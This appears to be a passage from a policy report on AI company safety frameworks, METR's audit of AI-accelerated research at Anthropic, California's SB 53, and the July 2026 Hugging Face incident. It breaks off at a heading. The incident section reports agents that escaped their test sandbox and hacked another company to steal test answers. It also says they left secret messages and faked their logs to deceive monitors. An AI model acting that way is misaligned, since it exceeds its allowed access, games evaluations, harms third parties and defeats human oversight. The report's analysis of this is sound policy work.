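Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 between the older models Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

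Anyone with the scores and dates can repeat this calculation, which makes the limit much easier to audit than the dollar estimates. But a company could improve its models at four times the old rate indefinitely without reaching the limit. After a year it would have gained three extra years of progress, three times what Anthropic's wording requires. It would be better to count the extra progress itself and set the limit at one extra year, however quickly the company gained it. By that measure, Mythos Preview represented about 0.6 of an extra year.

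An auditor would also need information that companies seldom publish. A company can lower its apparent rate by delaying a release, so the auditor needs the date when staff could first use each model and the scores of models the company has not released. The benchmarks and test set-ups have to stay comparable over time. The auditor would also need figures on staff and computing power to find out whether AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever the cause, because the dangers arrive sooner.

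### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated this question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

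They needed the company's data because METR's own tests were no longer hard enough. In June, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the same problem for public models in November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which progress was 1.9 times faster, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

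When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that an outsider who looked only at public models could have missed the acceleration and inferred a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. He thinks scores from unreleased models rule out that explanation.

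METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. That share matters because Anthropic's April policy compared progress with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic is therefore close to double its past rate but further from double the rate without AI. An auditor would have to settle which comparison the threshold requires before deciding whether Anthropic had crossed it.

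Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts.

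### What Anthropic had told the public

In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

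METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

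The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it would be hard to call false. But it left out the uncertainty that mattered most for judging whether the company had crossed a threshold of two. Under California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, Anthropic could argue that it wrote the sentence in good faith. A lawyer could test that argument only with access to the private version.

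METR's May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February, found a different kind of fault (METR, 2026). Other evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to agree that the risk from automated research was very low, but it judged the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Such mistakes are easy to correct once somebody outside the company sees the data.

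On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy permits either basis for declaring the threshold met. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

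Anthropic was right not to wait for a precise measurement, because a warning should come early. But an expectation is harder for an outsider to check than a measurement, and the relevant forecasts were among the evidence that METR could not publish. If another company expected its progress to stay just below double, an auditor would have to challenge its forecast of models that did not yet exist.

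### How much assurance the public got

Brundage and colleagues proposed a four-level scale for audits. Level 1 was the best practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading models. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company as well as individual models. Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

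METR's assessment seems to fall between levels 1 and 2. METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, which went well beyond an ordinary model test. But it examined only one question, using mostly data that Anthropic supplied and an index that Anthropic had built. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

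The redactions alone do not lower the level. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may see only a summary, but they want the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report. Investors likewise rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice. But financial auditors work to established standards and a public body can inspect their work, whereas readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR.

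Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence. The European Commission could also use its power to demand information, if it needs the evidence to assess compliance. Either would be better than publishing everything, because officials could test the conclusion without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in Illinois's audits, where a company pays its auditor directly. Anthropic did give METR free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens.

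An evaluator can still become dependent on the company that gives it access. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. No law required the assessment. California had dropped its audit requirement before passing SB 53, and the audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028. A company that dislikes one evaluator's findings can invite a different evaluator next time or stop inviting them.

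Staff also move between companies and evaluators. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move in either direction between developers and auditors. (Three of Brundage's co-authors work at METR.)

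Anthropic's control over the text changed during the autumn. For METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) stated that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would never have learned of it. METR's right in November to disclose redactions was therefore an improvement, even though Anthropic made much more use of its right to redact.

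Brundage and colleagues want to standardise these terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of listed American companies, and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. In a simple version, each developer would pay a fee to a regulator, which would choose the auditor. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and there are few qualified evaluators to choose from.

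### False precision

A figure such as "$67.9 billion" is less precise than it looks. It starts from a total of $500 billion that could be wrong by a factor of five in one direction or two in the other, and Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type of attack so that they would add up to that total. If a law set a limit of $1 billion in expected harm, a company could choose slightly lower estimates for a few assumptions and report that it complied. A judge might also give the number more weight than an honest "we don't know".

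But companies already rely on such numbers, whether or not they write them down. Suppose Tarn considers $50 million a year the most harm its model may add, and offers the model to everyone. If each extortion attempt on a city's water has a 6% chance of succeeding and a success costs $100 million, Tarn's decision makes sense only if it expects at most 11 attempts a year. There were ten without AI, so Tarn is in effect assuming that its model will lead to at most one more.

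Once Tarn writes that down, a police officer who investigates extortion can judge whether it is believable. If Tarn writes only that the risk is "acceptable", nobody can usefully dispute it. The written number may still be wrong, and nobody can tell from the release decision which number Tarn had in mind, because Tarn might have expected 30 attempts and a much lower chance of success.

The reply justifies making companies disclose their estimates, with ranges and the assumption most likely to reverse the decision, but it doesn't justify fining them for exceeding an estimate. A legal limit should depend on something testers can observe, such as a completed attack or a change in an index. Even then, the law has to specify the method before anyone knows the result. METR's estimates of a single company's progress over the same period ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a limit of two would have fallen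 in the middle of the range.

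## How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026 before announcing in November that it had met the threshold. It could reword the threshold because developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them at any time. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, so a revision may change the developer's legal duties as well as its tests. Anthropic loosened many of its promises, but it started before any such law applied to it, so the changes are not clear evidence that these laws reward vague promises.

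### Promises to halt

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

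That language is gone from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. But protecting model weights from theft by states, which the old policy required only for more capable models, is now just a recommendation to the industry.

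Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, calls the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for making it seem more binding. He also does not believe that any leading developer would pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

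A commenter on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had called the Responsible Scaling Policy an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the rewrite as abandoning many earlier commitments.

Williams and Freund also thought a real pause unlikely. But they note that under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought Anthropic public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. An auditor could have asked whether the required safeguards were in place before release, but under the new policy can mostly ask whether Anthropic explained its decision to go ahead.

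OpenAI has kept more of its original rule. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the 2023 version as limiting deployment or development according to a model's level of risk. The 2025 version still has such limits, which were part of the reason OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026. Anterola and colleagues report that nine of the twelve frameworks METR compared in 2025 had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

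### Tests and numbers

Anthropic's 2023 policy set several rules that an outsider with the company's records could have checked. It specified tests in advance and required the company to assess its models at least every three months. It also set a figure for the computation to use on elicitation, and a sixfold safety buffer in training scale between the company's current models and the danger level.

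Anthropic's log of policy updates lists where the company fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, though the text could be read as requiring an update. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance.

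In October 2024, Anthropic made the policy more flexible. It extended the interval to six months and replaced the pre-specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also replaced the buffer with an informal estimate of how much future models might improve. Anthropic said it made these changes because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

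The longer interval was reasonable, since a three-day delay harms nobody and rushing makes tests worse. Dropping the buffer did more harm, because outsiders could no longer say that the company's margin was too small, though Anthropic was probably right that nobody could calculate a buffer reliably.

Anthropic also clarified what doubling the rate of AI progress means, with a worked example in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision. If a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

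The same revision clarified that the threshold was harder to reach than some readers might have thought. Suppose progress would slow from ten points a year to four without AI's help, and AI keeps it at ten. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The April wording left it unclear whether this would meet the threshold. In July Anthropic decided that it would not, because overall progress has not accelerated. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold four months later.

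Google DeepMind had fewer numbers to remove from its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the capability levels for misuse in versions 2.0 and 3 of Google DeepMind's framework as qualitative. The company expects these levels to change through "ongoing analysis" but does not explain in the framework how that analysis works.

### What competitors do

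All three companies have linked their safeguards to what other developers do. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle.

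In 2026 Anthropic reversed the starting point. It used to begin with strong safeguards that it might relax if its competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen in certain circumstances:

- If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
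- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply, so an auditor would find it very hard to show that the company had broken one of these promises.

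It is also unclear whether the first two promises apply yet. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based its November announcement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, so the announcement did not establish that any existing model qualifies.

OpenAI's 2025 framework takes other developers into account through "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what others already pose. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. The company can also consider rival models when deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable (see the section on cyber offence).

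These clauses can let companies use each other's weaker safeguards to justify weakening their own. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, and a rival both promise only to avoid adding much to the existing danger. If the rival stops checking its customers' identities, Tarn can argue that dropping its own checks would add little. The rival can then cite Tarn's decision to justify weakening another safeguard. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

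As a partial safeguard against this, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison. Anthropic must also acknowledge when it considers the total risk significant, even if its own contribution is small.

### One policy for the law and another for everything else

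On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The explanation appeared in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is also meant to meet other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained the company's voluntary statement of best practice. Anthropic's summary of its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, describes what each document covers.

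| Risk | Voluntary policy | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | No | Yes |
| Cyber offence | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research | Yes | Not listed |

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of misuse than its voluntary policy, but the voluntary policy covers a danger not listed in SB 53. The two documents also define "catastrophic risk" differently. In the voluntary policy, it means something like a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic uses California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion only in the compliance framework.

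This arrangement probably reduces Anthropic's legal exposure. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has designated the compliance document as that framework. Publishing a Risk Report late would break Anthropic's voluntary policy, but California's Attorney General could sue over it only if the compliance document or the statute contained a matching duty.

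The voluntary policy still has some legal weight, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Anthropic wrote in that policy that it was maintaining its ASL-3 protections when it had switched them off, the Attorney General could sue. Arguing that it was using its own definition of catastrophe would be a weak defence, since anything that destabilised the world would almost certainly exceed California's thresholds. A broken promise would be harder to punish, because Anthropic may have intended to keep it when it made the promise.

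Companies have a good reason to keep two documents. If every ambitious goal became an enforceable promise, a cautious lawyer would advise the company not to publish any. But readers may assume that a regulator can enforce the better-known policy. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it dropped its pause commitment openly and with a long explanation, but that commitment was in the policy it had designated as voluntary.

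OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. The document is both OpenAI's framework under California law and the public summary of the framework OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

The split matters for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on a table of safeguards in the Preparedness Framework. The new document has no such table. In it, OpenAI promises to implement "appropriate" safeguards and not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The promise not to deploy is firm, but OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. A watchdog making the same accusation today would first have to show that breaking the older framework also breaks the newer one.

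OpenAI has not linked the new document to that dispute, and Anthropic had split its policies before the dispute began. OpenAI also had to address risks it might otherwise have left out. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the EU code's four compulsory risks, although OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has published no tiers for this risk.

### How the frameworks scored

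In their December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit group, assessed twelve companies' frameworks as they stood just before Anthropic's rewrite. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, and with each score they gave quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They assessed only the documents, so a company could score well for promises it ignored.

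Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best answer to each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

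Even combined, the companies' best practices score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this well. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unfamiliar dangers. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, rather than safeguards.

Immature testing can't explain all of the weakness in the companies' safety frameworks, because some of it is in governance. Other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and a company does not need better science to appoint an auditor. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

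Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They note that without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Under SB 53, OpenAI now promises to publish a log of material changes to its legal framework, with justifications, within 30 days, but the law does not clearly require the same for voluntary policies.

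### Did the laws make the promises vaguer?

The dates give only limited support to the idea that they did.

| Date | Laws | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first versions |
| 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act; California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Google DeepMind publishes its first version; Anthropic drops pre-specified tests in October |
| March to May 2025 | Experts publish the third draft of the EU code | Anthropic makes two smaller revisions; OpenAI rewrites its framework |
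| July to September 2025 | The final EU code appears and the duties begin; California enacts SB 53 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework, then drops its pause commitment |
| March to May 2026 | New York finalises the RAISE Act | Google revises its framework; OpenAI publishes its legal framework |
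| July to August 2026 | Illinois passes its law; EU fines become possible | Anthropic publishes version 3.4 |

Anthropic gave up its pre-specified tests almost a year before California enacted SB 53. In February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law, Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0 of the company's safety framework. By the time Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it had already moved its legal duties into another document, so it had little legal reason to weaken the voluntary framework.

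The laws may still have influenced the rewrite. Companies could see regulation coming from 2024 and may have adjusted their wording early. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky mentions legal exposure as a reason for the rewrite, but companies seldom disclose that motive. The laws may also have served as a model. Anthropic (2026) writes in its announcement of version 3.0 that its new public but non-binding goals borrow from the transparency approach it has championed for legislation.

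OpenAI's compliance framework commits the company to fewer specific safeguards than its voluntary one, which is the best evidence that legal force encourages vagueness. But the law also made both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents broader. For example, Anthropic never settled on a cyber threshold in its voluntary policy, but its compliance framework has tiers for cyber offence.

Competition explains more of what Anthropic dropped in February 2026. The company argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It gave up the two promises that could have slowed it most, to pause and to protect its models from states, and kept the ASL-3 safeguards it could already maintain. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the higher standard in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. However, Anthropic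 writes that a situation in which it pauses while others move ahead without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's failure to measure risk explains why it gave up its pre-specified tests in 2024 better than competition does, and the company also gives it as a reason for the 2026 rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it is unlikely to persuade them if it is unsure whether it has crossed one.

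Yet uncertainty alone did not force Anthropic to drop anything. It could have treated doubt as a reason to apply the stricter rules, as it did with Claude Opus 4. What seems to have mattered is doubt about thresholds with expensive consequences, and several of Anthropic's changes came just as its models approached a threshold:

- In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it exempted the ASL-3 security standard from having to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from jailbreaks available to many users, and that few employees could steal a model.
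- On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.
- In April 2026 it acknowledged that many models already met the literal wording of its higher biological threshold. In May it rewrote the threshold to ask whether a model can replace scarce specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds.

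Each change has a defensible reason, and the new biological wording describes the danger better than "significantly help" did. When Anthropic removed the research threshold, it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models. But under the old policy, if a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In a Risk Report, it has to describe the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it, even if the risk is high.

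Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed the highest thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because Anthropic's policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He argues that people can assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome answer does not stop the company's work.

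That supports learning as a third explanation, and some of the evidence for it is good. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks much stronger, because it gave many teams one demanding but achievable goal. He wanted more goals of that kind, and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists them. By 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report. This shows that those two goals were achievable, but not that they were demanding.

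The Risk Reports are a clearer improvement. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months and include internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. Williams and Freund write that no other leading company explains its decisions in such a structured way. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but came to think that honesty about its limits was better than promises Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

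Anthropic has also strengthened outside review, though it kept much of the discretion. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Until July the company promised the full text of its reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it now promises it to at least 200 employees.

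Competition and failed measurement explain the loosening better than the laws do. The laws' main effect was probably to give companies a reason to put enforceable promises in a separate document. A law that enforces only a company's own thresholds can't stop the company from changing them. If competition is the main cause, companies need a common minimum that none can drop. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic has itself proposed letting governments block dangerous models, with fines linked to global revenue.

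A fixed legal threshold would increase the pressure Karnofsky describes, because a company that admitted crossing it could face a ban as well as a delay. The law would therefore need someone other than the company to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

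## The Hugging Face incident and the lawsuits that followed

In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its most capable models. During a test of cyber ability that summer, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. State officials had decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, and Bonta based his suit on much older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. Those laws let a court consider any safety promise a company has made, not only those in the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

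### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to estimate the most the models could do. This is normal in such tests, because testers learn little about whether a model can carry out an attack if it refuses to try.

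The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. They left the isolated test environment, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

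The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that 700 agents joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

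Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police before anyone there knew whose models were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. The accounts of what OpenAI knew in between are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned only days later, from Hugging Face, that it had lost control. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed something odd but did not realise that the agents had got out. A court would want to know whether OpenAI detected the problem early or missed a warning, because that would be evidence of whether its monitoring worked.

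The immediate damage was limited. The agents obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database and used accounts on four other online services. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but by September it attributed the incident to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

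Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent report on the incident in late August. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the models did, but a court judging OpenAI would mostly need evidence of the company's own conduct.

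### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable event require harm that did not occur.

| Reportable event | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights and no known injury |
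| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No mass casualties, and no known damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no injury is known |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it | Disputed |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the legal think tank LawAI, divide the fourth kind into three conditions and find each uncertain.

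The model must first have used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log clearly deceives whoever monitors it, so this condition now seems to be met.

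The law also requires that the deception happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena's narrow reading of this exclusion fits the text better than KQED's, which would exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to find out whether the agents would deceive it.

The last condition is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. Nobody was hurt, and stealing an answer sheet is far less serious than causing more than 50 deaths. But the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, and the law lists both as routes to catastrophe. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident implied its models' "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". A regulator could reasonably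 have argued that the incident demonstrated a greater risk than anyone had established before.

Snow's answer was defensible given what the public knew on 10 August. The faked logs weakened it, though an official could still rely on the last condition.

A more basic problem with the wording is that a company must judge whether an incident shows an increased risk of catastrophe before it owes the state a report, but the state needs reports to judge that risk. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to earlier versions of the law limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In New York, according to Booth, RAISE Act sponsor Alex Bores wrote that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Bores blamed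 lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

Large developers must send California summaries of "any assessment" they have made of internal risks, according to the statute as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. California might have learned something from these summaries, but a company that has not assessed a risk has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to assess risks less thoroughly or not at all.

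### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

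Besides a lower threshold for reports, OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing, and to watch for serious incidents such as a model breaking into a computer system. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Such a law would have applied directly to the July test. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the company carefully monitored its staff's use of coding agents, but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

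Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could give OpenAI a regulatory "moat", because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025 while lobbying against state rules. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's main duties do. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

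A duty to monitor would be easier to enforce than a duty to set a sensible capability threshold. An auditor could check whether monitoring was running during a test and how long an alert went unanswered, without deciding how dangerous the model was.

### The Attorney General's complaint

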